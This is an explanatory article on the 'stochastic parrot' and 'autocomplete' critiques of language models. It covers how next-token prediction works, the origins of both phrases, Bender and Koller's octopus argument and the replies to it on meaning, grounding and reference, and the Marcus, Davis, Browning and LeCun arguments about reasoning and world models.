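# The "stochastic parrot" and "autocomplete" descriptions of language models, and how their predictions fared

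## How language models produce text, and where the two descriptions came from

"Stochastic parrot" and "autocomplete" are two descriptions of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Between 2020 and 2023, linguists, cognitive scientists and AI researchers used them to argue that these programs produce fluent text without understanding it, and often also that they lack any reliable ability. Both descriptions start from the fact that a language model generates text by predicting one small piece after another. What follows from that fact is still disputed. Salvaggio (2026), in a close reading of the paper that made "stochastic parrot" famous, calls the analogy "increasingly contested", and two of the paper's four authors wrote updates on it that year.

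### Predicting the next token

A language model is a program trained to assign probabilities to text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any stretch of text, the model calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary (tens of thousands or more) comes next. These probabilities add up to 1.

Multiplying such numbers gives the probability of a whole text. For a text made of the tokens w₁ to wₙ,

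P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

where the upright bar means "given". The equation is an identity of probability theory and holds for any text whatever. Approximation comes in only with the program that has to estimate each factor. Here is a short sentence with invented probabilities:

| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
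| (nothing) | The | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The | kettle | 0.001 | 0.00005 |
| The kettle | is | 0.2 | 0.00001 |
| The kettle is | hot | 0.1 | 0.000001 |
| The kettle is hot | . | 0.4 | 0.0000004 |

Any particular sentence is improbable, so a probability like four in ten million is useful when compared with the probabilities of other sentences. If "Tuesday" has a probability of one in a million after "The kettle is", and the other factors stay the same, then "The kettle is Tuesday." is 100,000 times less probable than "The kettle is hot."

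For decades engineers wanted language models mainly for comparing the plausibility of different strings. A speech recogniser, for example, has to choose between two transcripts that sound alike. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* lists machine translation, speech recognition, information retrieval and tagging among the uses. In her lecture slides, Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, describes a later shift from asking "Which string is more plausible?" to asking "What word comes next?"

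To generate text, a program repeatedly uses the model to choose the next token. Suppose that after "The kettle is" the model gives "on" a probability of 0.40, "boiling" 0.25, "hot" 0.10 and "empty" 0.05, and spreads the remaining 0.20 over thousands of other tokens. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1. It picks "on" if the number is below 0.40, "boiling" if it is between 0.40 and 0.65, "hot" if it is between 0.65 and 0.75, and so on. If the number is 0.71, the program adds "hot" to the text, feeds the longer text back into the model and draws again.

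The word "stochastic" refers to this draw. It means random in the sense of probability theory, not arbitrary. *In defense of stochastic parrots* compares the draw to dealing poker hands, where chance determines each hand but the hands follow a definite distribution over many deals. Operators can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, the probability of "on" in the kettle example rises from 0.40 to about 0.68, and that of "hot" falls from 0.10 to about 0.04. As T approaches zero, the program almost always picks the most probable token.

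The probabilities come from training. A model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, it receives passages of existing text, and at each position a procedure checks how much probability the model assigned to the token that came next. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so if the next token was "hot", the penalty is about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1 and about 1.6 for 0.2. The procedure then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this across billions of passages.

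### Why a phone keyboard is a weak comparison for the machinery

The simplest way to estimate next-word probabilities is to count. An n-gram model uses only the last few words and a table of how often each word followed them. If "kettle is" occurs 200 times in a collection of text and "hot" comes next in 20 of those cases, the estimated probability of "hot" is 0.1. Phone keyboards long suggested words using counts like these, or using small neural networks that also took in only a few preceding words.

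Counting word sequences quickly becomes impractical as the sequences get longer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible sequences of five words, and no collection of text contains more than a tiny fraction of them. Engineers therefore kept the window of words used for each prediction short, which left out earlier context. After "The kettle that Maria filled before the phone rang is", a model that uses only the previous two words must predict the next word from "rang is", without the word "kettle".

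All the models discussed below are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through dozens of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier positions to each list, using weights that the network calculates from the current text. The prediction for the word after "is" can thus use "kettle" nine words back, or a remark several pages earlier. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at once, roughly 1,500 words, and later models take in far more. Because the network calculates its probabilities instead of looking them up in a table of counts, it also gives usable ones for sequences that nobody has written before.

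The phone and the transformer both output a probability for each possible next word, but they calculate it very differently. The philosopher Henry Shevlin compared the two in July 2020, in *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*, a collection of nine short essays by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues. Shevlin wrote that GPT-3 was "in the most abstract sense" not so different from a phone's predictive text, but that its scale had brought a striking improvement over its predecessor on a range of tasks.

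### Base models, post-training, tools and agents

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. It continues whatever it is given. If the text is "What is the capital of France?", it may answer, or it may add more quiz questions, since lists of quiz questions are common on the internet. It also has no fixed character. Amanda Askell, then a researcher at OpenAI, which built GPT-3, noted in the collection by Zimmermann and colleagues that GPT-3 would write as Sarah, who likes science, or as Bob, who thinks science is nonsense, depending on how the prompt began.

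Post-training is later training that changes this behaviour. Developers train the model on example answers, train it towards those of its answers that people rate highly, or reward it when a checkable answer is correct, such as the result of a calculation or a program that passes its tests. The model still generates one token at a time, but its probabilities no longer reflect only what would be likely to come next in text from the internet.

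Tool use connects the model to other software. The model generates a request in an agreed format, such as for a web search or a calculation. The surrounding program carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. An agent is a language model that takes actions this way in a loop until the task ends or someone stops it.

These distinctions matter because the critics of 2020 and 2021 were writing about base models, or models adapted to a single task, not agents.

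### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019 but at first published only smaller versions. In the Digital Trends article *Language supermodel*, one of the company's policy researchers described this as a staged release. People used GPT-2 mostly for research and for demonstrations in which it continued an opening paragraph, and few relied on it for anything.

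GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger, at 175 billion parameters. OpenAI described it in a paper in May 2020, let selected people try it that July, and planned a commercial product for later that year (MIT Technology Review, 2020, *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good*). Its main novelty was that users could give it a new task with an instruction and a few examples, without further training. Early users had it write songs, press releases, guitar tabs and technical manuals. Murati (2022) of OpenAI, in *Language & Coding Creativity*, listed code generation, translation, classification and search among its uses, though it was built only to predict the next word. It was also clearly unreliable. Askell judged it far from human level on most tasks, and singled out its trouble telling whether one statement follows from another.

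ChatGPT, released on November 30, 2022, let anyone use a post-trained descendant of GPT-3 through a free chat window, which widened the audience from developers to the general public. Language Log's *Alexa down, ChatGPT up?* records that within about a week newspapers and magazines were suggesting it would replace internet search and end the college essay. GPT-4 followed in March 2023, available from the start to paying ChatGPT users and in Microsoft's Bing search engine, and people used it for programming, drafting and factual questions. The parrot and autocomplete descriptions were by then two or three years old, and writers applied them to the new systems largely unchanged.

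### Where the phrases came from

Regina Rini, a philosopher at York University in Canada, used the phrase "statistical parrot" in the same July 2020 collection. Rini expected that people online would soon stop checking whether they were dealing with "a fellow human or an all-electronic statistical parrot", so long as they got what they came for. This prediction is about people, and it would hold whether the language model was very capable or poor. Earlier in the collection, Justin Khoo of MIT argued that bots speak only as parrots do, because they have no intention to communicate and do not know what thoughts their words express. Khoo offered this as a reason to regulate them.

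Bender confirmed to O'Toole that she coined "stochastic parrot", as O'Toole reports in *Phrase* (2022), a note for a mailing list on the history of American English. The term entered print in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of ever larger language models that Bender, Gebru and colleagues wrote in late 2020 and published in March 2021. It defines a stochastic parrot, in a passage O'Toole quotes, as a system "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" by probability, "without any reference to meaning". Its abstract mentions BERT, GPT-2, GPT-3 and Switch-C, the largest models of their day. In an interview shortly before publication, Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper*, Bender said that English speakers supply meaning to well-formed English without noticing, and that the phrase was meant to keep them from being fooled.

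Google dismissed two of the paper's authors, Timnit Gebru in December 2020 and Margaret Mitchell in February 2021, though it described Gebru's departure as a resignation. Bender thought the paper owed much of its fame to the dismissals. Her page of press coverage, *Stochastic Parrots*, lists articles in German, Norwegian, Japanese, Marathi and Italian from before mid-March 2021. Days after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". In January 2024 the phrase won the American Dialect Society's special AI category for words of 2023, ahead of "ChatGPT" and "hallucination". In a column by Ben Zimmer, reproduced in Language Log's *Stochastic popinjay and Perso-Arabic art / adab*, Bender remarked that people who hope for human-level AI tend to hear the phrase as an insult to the machine.

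"Autocomplete" has no single inventor, but its most persistent user was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University. In June 2022, after a Google engineer announced that LaMDA, the company's conversational model, was sentient, Marcus replied in *Nonsense on Stilts* that it merely tries to be "the best version of autocomplete it can be". Later that year, in the Undark interview *Why Mastering Language Is So Difficult for AI*, he called GPT-3 an autocomplete system "just like with your phone" and added that a parrot was not a bad metaphor either. Livelier versions spread after ChatGPT, such as "autocomplete on steroids" and "spicy autocomplete". By 2023 the phrase could also imply that GPT-3 was great at spouting nonsense, nowhere near smart, and a danger to democracy, as it did in The Cleverest's blog post *GPT3 is Just Spicy Autocomplete*.

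### Three claims under two phrases

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the debate has lasted so long because nobody defined the parrot critique clearly enough to tell which version was at issue. According to the essay, some versions have been refuted and others still stand. People use "stochastic parrot" and "autocomplete" to make at least three claims, and different evidence bears on each.

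One claim is that language models do not understand. Khoo's remark about intentions and the definition by Bender and colleagues are both of this kind. Whether the claim is true depends on what understanding requires. If it requires an intention to communicate, or contact with the things that words refer to, then examination scores neither refute nor confirm the claim.

By contrast, anyone can test the claim that language models cannot do certain tasks, or cannot do them dependably, by giving them the tasks. Marcus told Undark that GPT-3 could not infer from Thomas Edison's death that he cannot be president now. He attributed such failures to a lack of understanding. The inference from a lack of understanding to an inability to do tasks is open to challenge, and David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, had already declined to make it. In his contribution to the 2020 collection,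 he described GPT-3's training as mindless and doubted whether a purely verbal system could understand, but still thought GPT-3 suggested a possible path to general intelligence.

The remaining claim is that people will credit fluent text with more knowledge and reliability than it has. This happens even with simple programs. People confided in ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that matched keywords and played a therapist, even though it could do almost nothing. The problem persists in more capable systems, because users get little practice in catching errors when a system is usually right. Testing this claim requires measuring both how often the text is false and how often people check it.

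## The argument that text alone cannot teach meaning

The most careful early case that language models do not understand language came in July 2020, eight months before the parrot paper, from Bender and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University in Germany. Their paper on natural language understanding, *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They were responding to researchers and journalists who wrote that BERT, a Google language model, "understood" sentences or the intent behind a web search.

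### Form, standing meaning and intent

Bender and Koller define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, the bytes of a file or the movements of a speaker's mouth. People produce form to tell someone something, to get something done or just to be sociable, and Bender and Koller call this purpose the communicative intent. It concerns something outside language, which may be a window the speaker wants open, a bank account or an imagined world.

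They define meaning as the relation between expressions and intents:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions in a language, I is the set of communicative intents, and E × I is the set of all pairs of an expression and an intent. M contains the pairs (e, i) in which a speaker can use e to evoke i. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e.

Speakers can usually use one expression with many intents. Someone might say "The kettle is hot" to warn a child or to promise a guest tea. The meaning that stays constant across these uses is called the standing meaning. Here it is roughly that a certain kettle has a high temperature. Bender and Koller represent the pairing of expressions with standing meanings as a further relation, C ⊆ E × S. A speaker picks an expression whose standing meaning suits the intent. The listener reconstructs the standing meaning, then guesses the intent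 from the situation and what the speaker probably has in mind. When a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to work out that the photographer wants a pose with one hand inside the coat.

The argument has four steps:

1. Meaning relates expressions to communicative intents, and intents concern things outside language.
2. The training data of a language model contain expressions but no intents.
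3. Expressions alone do not give a learner enough signal to work out the intents behind them.
4. A system trained only on expressions therefore cannot learn M. For the same reason it cannot learn C.

Training on the kettle sentence illustrates the second step, because the penalty on the word "hot" is the same whether the writer was warning a child or offering tea. Bender and Koller argue that more text does not help because it is only more form.

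Bender and Koller also cite research on children. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Infants learning English learned Mandarin sound distinctions from a few sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. Toddlers learn the name of a thing best when an adult names what they are both looking at. Television supplies pictures along with speech, though, so these findings are stronger evidence that children need interaction than that text alone cannot teach meaning.

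Bender and Koller also concluded that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", because it cannot connect what it writes to the world. They exempted systems given more than plain text, such as photographs alongside the words, records of whether a conversation succeeded, or human labels for whether one sentence follows from another.

### The octopus

The paper supports the third step mainly with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate uninhabited islands and exchange messages by telegraph through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and it eventually predicts B's replies to A accurately. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

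At first A and the octopus make small talk. The octopus does well because these messages are mainly social and its replies only need to be coherent.

Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. The octopus does not know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to and cannot build the device. But it has noticed that these words occur in similar contexts to "nail" and "mango", and that B often answered messages of that kind with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends the same reply. A may well be satisfied, but only because A supplies all the meaning in the reply.

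Finally, a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. A useful answer requires matching words to things, as well as reasoning and some invention, so the octopus's reply would reveal the deception if A survived to read it. Bender and Koller also tried the bear message on GPT-2, and its replies were no help either.

Readers disagreed about what the story was supposed to establish. In *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the discussion at the conference where the paper appeared, Michael (2020) holds that Bender and Koller meant it as an illustration, not a test for real systems. Bender wrote in the conference chat that the point was to show what the octopus's input lacks, not when the octopus could fool A. On that reading, no language model's performance could count against the argument. In the same chat, Koller expected that unrestricted conversation would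 eventually expose a learner that had seen only form. As Michael observes, this is a weak prediction, because it requires only that the system fail some test, so passing any particular test does not refute it.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) retold the octopus story so that the castaways might never notice the switch. They remarked that language models already gave plausible replies to questions like the one about the catapult. They thought the puzzle about meaning would remain even if the octopus answered everything well.

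### The Chinese Room and the Chinese dictionary

Their version makes the octopus example more like an older thought experiment. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who speaks no Chinese, shut in a room with a library of rulebooks. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the person follows the rules to write answers and passes them back. To the people outside, the room seems to understand Chinese, but Searle argued that nothing in it does.

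Searle assumed that someone could manipulate symbols well enough to pass for a Chinese speaker, and denied that this would be understanding. Bender and Koller also distinguish manipulating symbols from understanding, but they question Searle's assumption. Someone who knew Chinese could have written the rulebooks in his room, whereas the octopus has to work out its rules from form alone, and they doubt those rules would be good enough.

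Bender and Koller draw on the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 described the symbol grounding problem, which is how the symbols in a system can mean something in themselves and not just to the people who read them. Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese only from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each unknown word leads to a definition made of other unknown words, so the learner never reaches the things the words stand for. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that Harnad's target was narrower than Searle's. Harnad was concerned with programs that apply explicit rules to symbols, and he hoped to solve the problem by using neural networks to link the symbols to sensory input. Bender and Koller extend the problem to neural networks whose only input is text.

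### From the octopus to the parrot

Bender and colleagues adopted this conclusion in 2021, writing that the training data of language models "is only form", and then asked why the output still seems meaningful. The passage that ends with "stochastic parrot" is in a subsection called "Coherence in the Eye of the Beholder". It begins with an example from GPT-3. Given a prompt about the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary company, the model had produced a series of questions and answers that included a detailed biography of the group's leader.

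Bender and colleagues call a language model's text only "seemingly" coherent. When people communicate, they have intents, rely on shared knowledge, and keep track of what the other person is thinking. Readers of a stranger's text do much the same, forming a partial picture of the writer and interpreting the words accordingly. They cannot help doing this with a machine's text too. But according to the paper, that text is not grounded in an intent, in "any model of the world, or any model of the reader's state of mind". The paper argues that if one side of the exchange has no meaning, the meaning that the other side perceives is an illusion. The stochastic parrot sentence is the conclusion of this argument, and the paper derives several predicted harms from it.

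The part about readers is well supported, as ELIZA shows, but it does not by itself show that the text is meaningless, because readers contribute just as much when the writer is human. The claim that language models have no model of the world concerns the inside of the program. It goes further than Bender and Koller had gone in 2020, when they allowed that language models learn "some reflection of meaning". Bender and colleagues inferred it from the training data, which never included sharing thoughts with a listener, and not from examining a model. The inference works only if a model cannot come to contain what its training data lack, which critics had already disputed.

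A footnote proposes judging whether a system has communicative intent by asking whether the system, or the organisation that runs it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. This makes intent partly a matter of responsibility, and a company could accept liability for its chatbot's statements without changing the program.

### Objections that accept the definition

Researchers were divided. Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, thought it far from obvious that models of this kind could ever achieve understanding, but knew of no definitive reason why they could not. In a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers, cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

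Some critics attack the third step of the argument, that a model cannot learn intents because they are absent from the data, without disputing Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. Michael's essay makes this case, although Michael ultimately sides in part with Bender and Koller. Statistical models often infer things that their data does not directly record. For instance, a model given only a shop's daily sales might infer that there are two kinds of day, one when umbrellas sell and one when ice cream does. Someone would still have to tell it that the first kind is called rainy, but that adds little to what it has already inferred.

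Michael applies this to colour words. Suppose the octopus has learned from the cable where every colour word lies on the scales from light to dark, from warm to cool and from saturated to washed out, without knowing what any of these terms mean. It then climbs ashore and asks A to show it something light, something warm, something saturated, and their opposites. It can now use "lavender" correctly, though nobody has ever shown it anything lavender. Michael says it learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land". Bender conceded in the chat that a learner with a "toe hold" could in principle get a long way using the patterns in language. The dispute is then about how much contact with the world a learner needs before text can supply the rest.

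Text may itself contain some of the grounding a learner needs. For example, programmers write tests into their code that state what result a function should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner could learn the meaning of code from such tests, but they counted the tests as partial grounding and thought a developer would have to build in the ability to recognise and interpret them. Michael doubts that this ability has to be built in. When a model has to predict the token after "the result should equal", the best way to reduce its prediction error is to work out the result.

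*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) formalized this point mathematically. Its hypothetical learner can choose any two expressions and any surrounding text, and is told whether the expressions have the same value there. The learner succeeds if it can represent every expression in a way that shows which expressions are equal in each context.

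This is always possible if each expression has one fixed value. In a language of sums, the learner goes through all possible strings from shortest to longest and queries whether each one equals the given expression. The first match for both "2+6" and "5+3" is "8", so the two sums get the same representation. The learner can then tell which sums are equal, though it has not connected "8" with eight of anything.

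The method can fail when values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues construct programs that print whether a number n is smaller than a hidden number M, which may be infinite. If the learner tries 1, 10 and 1,000 and all are smaller than M, then M could be 1,001 or infinite. However many numbers the learner tries, some finite M fits the answers as well as an infinite one does.

Merrill and colleagues present this as strengthening Bender and Koller's position, but the support is limited. The theorem requires a learner that never makes a mistake in any of infinitely many contexts. But if n cannot exceed a million, about 20 questions are enough to find where the answers change, since each question can halve the range. Contact with the world would not remove the obstacle either, because someone who could run the programs but not look up M would learn only whether each number tried was below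 it. Merrill and colleagues prove nothing about natural language, though they expect it to be harder than code.

In *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, a lesson plan for undergraduates, Guerzhoy (2024) compares the octopus to an astronomer. Early astronomers saw lights moving across the sky without knowing what moved them. Several theories fitted their observations, and Copernicus's first models predicted no better than the best Earth-centred ones. A preference for simpler theories can help astronomers choose between them, and an octopus with that preference could look for the simplest world that would explain the messages. Guerzhoy sees no clear reason why this should be impossible, and notes that language models learned to add, which Bender and Koller had thought no pure language model could do.

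However, the simplest theory of the messages may get the structure of island life right without establishing which things have that structure. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that philosophers have long known that one structure is easy to match to another, so a match alone does not make a symbol stand for coconuts. One of Guerzhoy's questions for students suggests a way around this problem. The castaways might discuss numbers such as π, which are the same under the sea, and the octopus could use these as reference points.

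Michael still thinks the argument is useful on the subject of causes. The octopus only listens and never gets to change something and see what follows, so it may pick up regularities that break down once rare events, such as bear attacks, become common. Michael also notes that a text-trained model takes in facts along with popular beliefs, school lessons and news reports, which largely overlap. The training objective doesn't single out the facts, so people who want a system that states facts have to add that requirement themselves.

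### Meaning as a network of concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, which they take to assume that a word gets its meaning from its referent, the thing in the world it stands for. But "justice" has no obvious referent, and people understand "aphid-sized accordion" although none exists. The assumption is also a problem for words for ordinary objects, such as postage stamps. A country could make its stamps of clear glass, or larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use a scent as a stamp. Nobody had these in mind when learning the word, yet they are recognisably stamps, because one pays for them and attaches them to a letter to have it delivered.

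Piantadosi and Hill favour the theory that a word's meaning lies mainly in its conceptual role, or how the concept relates to other concepts. They compare this to the equation f = ma, which relates force, mass and acceleration. Most people who use the equation can say little about what a force ultimately is, but their thoughts about force still have meaning.

If meaning is like this, text contains much evidence about it. People's concepts shaped what they wrote, so a learner may be able to infer the relations between those concepts from the writing, much as one can infer a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's motion. Whether a particular model has done so depends on how its internal states relate to each other. According to Piantadosi and Hill, nobody can determine that from the training data or from the fact that the model predicts words.

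"Meaning without reference in large language models" separately addresses communicative intent, arguing that a model's sentence has an intended meaning in the sense that it comes from an internal state with a conceptual role. The paper also says that large models probably do some implicit planning of what they write, which was largely conjecture in 2022.

Bender and Koller had anticipated the objection that meaning could consist of relations among expressions. They replied that such relations are at best a deeper kind of syntax, and that calling them meaning ignores people's use of language to convey intents. The two sides still agree on much of what the octopus can and cannot do. Piantadosi and Hill accept that it could not pick out a coconut, which they count as one missing part of its concept of a coconut. Bender and Koller agree that it could learn which words are similar, but they call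 this a weak reflection of meaning. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which part should be called meaning. Experiments can test how well a system that has only the relations can advise on catapults and bears.

In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt objects to a similar argument by the computer scientist Christopher Manning. Manning points out that someone who has never seen or heard a shehnai learns something about the word from being told that it is a traditional Indian oboe, and he concludes that language models learn meanings from text too. Durt replies, much as Harnad did with his dictionary example, that the explanation works only for a person who already understands "Indian" and "oboe". Babies make sense of other people's behaviour before they know any words, and all later learning from text builds on that. But Durt adds that the patterns models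 derive from human writing compensate remarkably well for the missing context.

### Whether a model's words refer

Suppose ants crawling over sand happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and Luke, a logic student, sends the same words in a text message. The proof was actually Kurt Gödel's, so Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, but the ants have said nothing about anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask whether a language model's output is more like Luke's message or the ants' tracks.

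Luke's message can be about Peano even if Luke doesn't know who Peano was. It would still be about Peano if the only sentence Luke had ever read about him were false and its description fit Gödel instead. According to the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, this is because Luke picked up the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. Their view is called externalism, because it holds that what a word refers to depends largely on things outside the speaker's mind. Similarly, a person who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still say something false by pointing at an elm and calling it a beech.

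Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to the second step of Bender and Koller's argument. A language model's training text is more than bare form, because people have used its words to refer to things, and the words have that history whether or not the model can access it. If a model belongs to the language community in the relevant sense, its word "Peano" refers to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have shown that it belongs.

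They also say explicitly that Bender and Koller were asking a different question, whether a model can *learn* how words relate to the world. Reference requires only that the words *have* that relation. A model's word "coconut" could refer to coconuts even if the model couldn't recognise one or tell why A brought them up. The externalist argument therefore doesn't affect Bender and Koller's claim about learning M, but it weakens the 2021 claim that the meaning of a model's text exists only in the reader.

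This argument is also weakest on intentions, since a word may refer only if the speaker intends to use it as the community does. Mandelkern and Linzen reject demanding versions of this condition because small children refer to things without thinking about language communities. They leave open whether a model can meet an undemanding version. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that speakers can refer to things they know nothing about, but that this does not show they can refer without intending to.

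Coelho Mollo and Millière look for a connection to the world that does not rely on intentions. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding, including links from words to sensory impressions and links from words to other words, and argue that only a link to the things words refer to would solve Harnad's problem. Cameras would not be enough, because even a model trained on complete recordings of everything that millions of people had seen, heard and done would have only recordings.

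To have meaning, on their account, an internal state needs a causal connection that makes it carry information about a thing, and a history of learning or selection that gives it the job of carrying that information. The history makes error possible. Smoke carries information about fire but cannot be wrong about it, while a nerve cell that evolved to detect edges makes a mistake when it fires at a blank wall. Text can provide the causal connection indirectly. For example, most people can talk about enriched uranium without ever having been near it.

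The job is harder to find in a base model, because its predictions are judged only against more text. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a prompt with worked examples can sometimes set a standard that involves the world, but their main candidate is post-training with human ratings. Developers tell raters to prefer truthful answers, so a false statement fails by a standard outside the text. This is open to question, since raters can reward only what they believe to be true. In mathematics and coding, at least, training can avoid that problem by rewarding answers that a program has checked.

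Coelho Mollo and Millière say they do not claim that such a model understands anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what the result is worth if it is not evidence of understanding. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, considers the problem unsolved because he thinks grounding is something living organisms achieve through encounters with a world that matters to them. Bender and Koller's argument does not settle the question, because it covers only systems trained solely to predict text. They accepted that a system that also learns from people's labels might pick up some aspects of meaning.

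## The argument that word prediction gives fluency without reliable reasoning

Other critics were more concerned with what language models would get wrong than with what counts as meaning. They argued that a program can become very good at predicting words while learning little about how the things described behave. Such a program would write fluently but make mistakes wherever familiar word patterns do not lead to the right answer. This claim is about performance, so tests can refute it, and it does not depend on Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. One of these critics, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, granted that language models understand some things but still expected them to fail.

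### No model of the world

Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, made this argument about GPT-3 in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in MIT Technology Review in August 2020. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague ran their roughly 150 prompts. In one, someone with a bad cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, cannot smell the mixture, and drinks it out of thirst. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

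Marcus and Davis thought this happened because GPT-3 learns only how people use words in relation to other words. They guessed that it ended the juice story with a death because sentences about drinking something one cannot smell are often followed by one. They could not count how such passages usually end, since OpenAI kept the training data secret. A person would consider whether grape juice is dangerous. According to Marcus and Davis, GPT-3 never infers that grape juice is a drink, or that lawyers do not wear bathing suits to court. They concluded that its answers would be unreliable wherever such knowledge matters.

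Marcus and Davis also found that GPT-3 chose correctly when they reworded the juice problem as a choice between "dangerous" and "safe". An optimist could argue that GPT-3 had been able to solve the problem all along and failed only because of the first wording. They replied that users cannot tell in advance which wording will work. One correct choice between two options is weak evidence for either side, because a guess would be right half the time. But the reply shows that their claim was about reliability, so a model could often be right without refuting it.

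The blogger Scott Alexander objected in 2022 that the failures Marcus found kept disappearing in larger models of the same kind. In his reply, *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus agreed that some of his examples no longer produced failures, but saw no sign that the newer systems had a causal model of the world. He offered to bet that he and Davis, given unrestricted access to GPT-4, would find "lots of examples" of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. He named no error rate, so the bar was low. Two people asking hundreds of questions could find several failures in a system that is right 98% of the time.

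### The case for adding symbols

In March 2022 the magazine Nautilus published Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Deep learning means training many-layered neural networks, such as transformers. Two years earlier, researchers at OpenAI had described "scaling laws", which say that language models improve predictably as they grow and receive more data. Many in the field took this as a reason to keep building larger models.

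Marcus answered that the scaling laws measure how well a model predicts words, not how well it comprehends them. He added that they are observed trends and might stop, as Moore's law about computer chips arguably had. He cited studies from DeepMind and Google in which larger models became more fluent but improved less, or not at all, in truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. His essay's title was bolder than its text, which suggested that deep learning was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person.

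Marcus proposed combining neural networks with symbol manipulation, the method of ordinary software. A program with the rule x = y + 2 works even for numbers nobody has entered before. Neural networks, he argued, instead estimate answers from similar examples, so they do well near their training data and poorly on unfamiliar cases. He wrote that such errors were tolerable in a photo app but not in radiology or driving.

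For evidence he pointed to a 2021 contest in NetHack, a computer game that generates a new dungeon every time. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entry by three to one. He gave four reasons for hybrids:

- People have already recorded much of the world's knowledge in symbols.
- Deep learning struggled even with arithmetic.
- Symbolic programs handle complex reasoning, databases and formal proofs of correctness better.
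- Neural networks are hard to inspect.

The contest involved game-playing programs, so it is only indirect evidence about language models. The first reason is also weaker against language models than against other neural networks, since language models learn from recipes and history books too. But AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat leading players at Go, combined a neural network with a symbolic search through possible moves. Its success supports his view that hybrids can do what neither part does alone.

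### Knowledge that is not in words

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and did not want to return to symbolic AI. He objected to the data language models were trained on. In August 2022 he and Jacob Browning, a philosopher of AI at New York University, argued in *AI and the limits of language* that symbolic AI and the enthusiasm for language models both make the mistake of treating all knowledge as sentences.

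Language works well for describing separate objects, their properties and their relations, but poorly for conveying an irregular shape, the working of a complicated mechanism or the movements needed to surf a wave. People store this kind of knowledge as images, maps and practised skills, and they rely on it when they read. For example, a reader who sees "the box was in the pen" has to know the sizes of boxes, ink pens and playpens to tell which kind of pen the writer means.

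Browning and LeCun accepted that predicting words teaches a model real skills. A puzzle has few right answers and endless wrong ones, so a model that regularly predicts a right one has to learn something about solving puzzles. They called this understanding shallow, like that of a student who has picked up a subject's jargon. Such a model could explain long division without being able to do it, or list offensive words to avoid and then use them. They therefore predicted that training on text would never bring a system close to human intelligence, even if it went on "until the heat death of the universe".

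Some of their examples do not follow from the argument. Long division is a written procedure, and a model could in principle learn it from text. They also say that language models can remember roughly a paragraph, but GPT-3 could already take in more. Engineers could extend that memory without giving a model any experience of the world. The argument is more persuasive for surfing and driving, because little of either skill is written down.

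### Prediction without explanation

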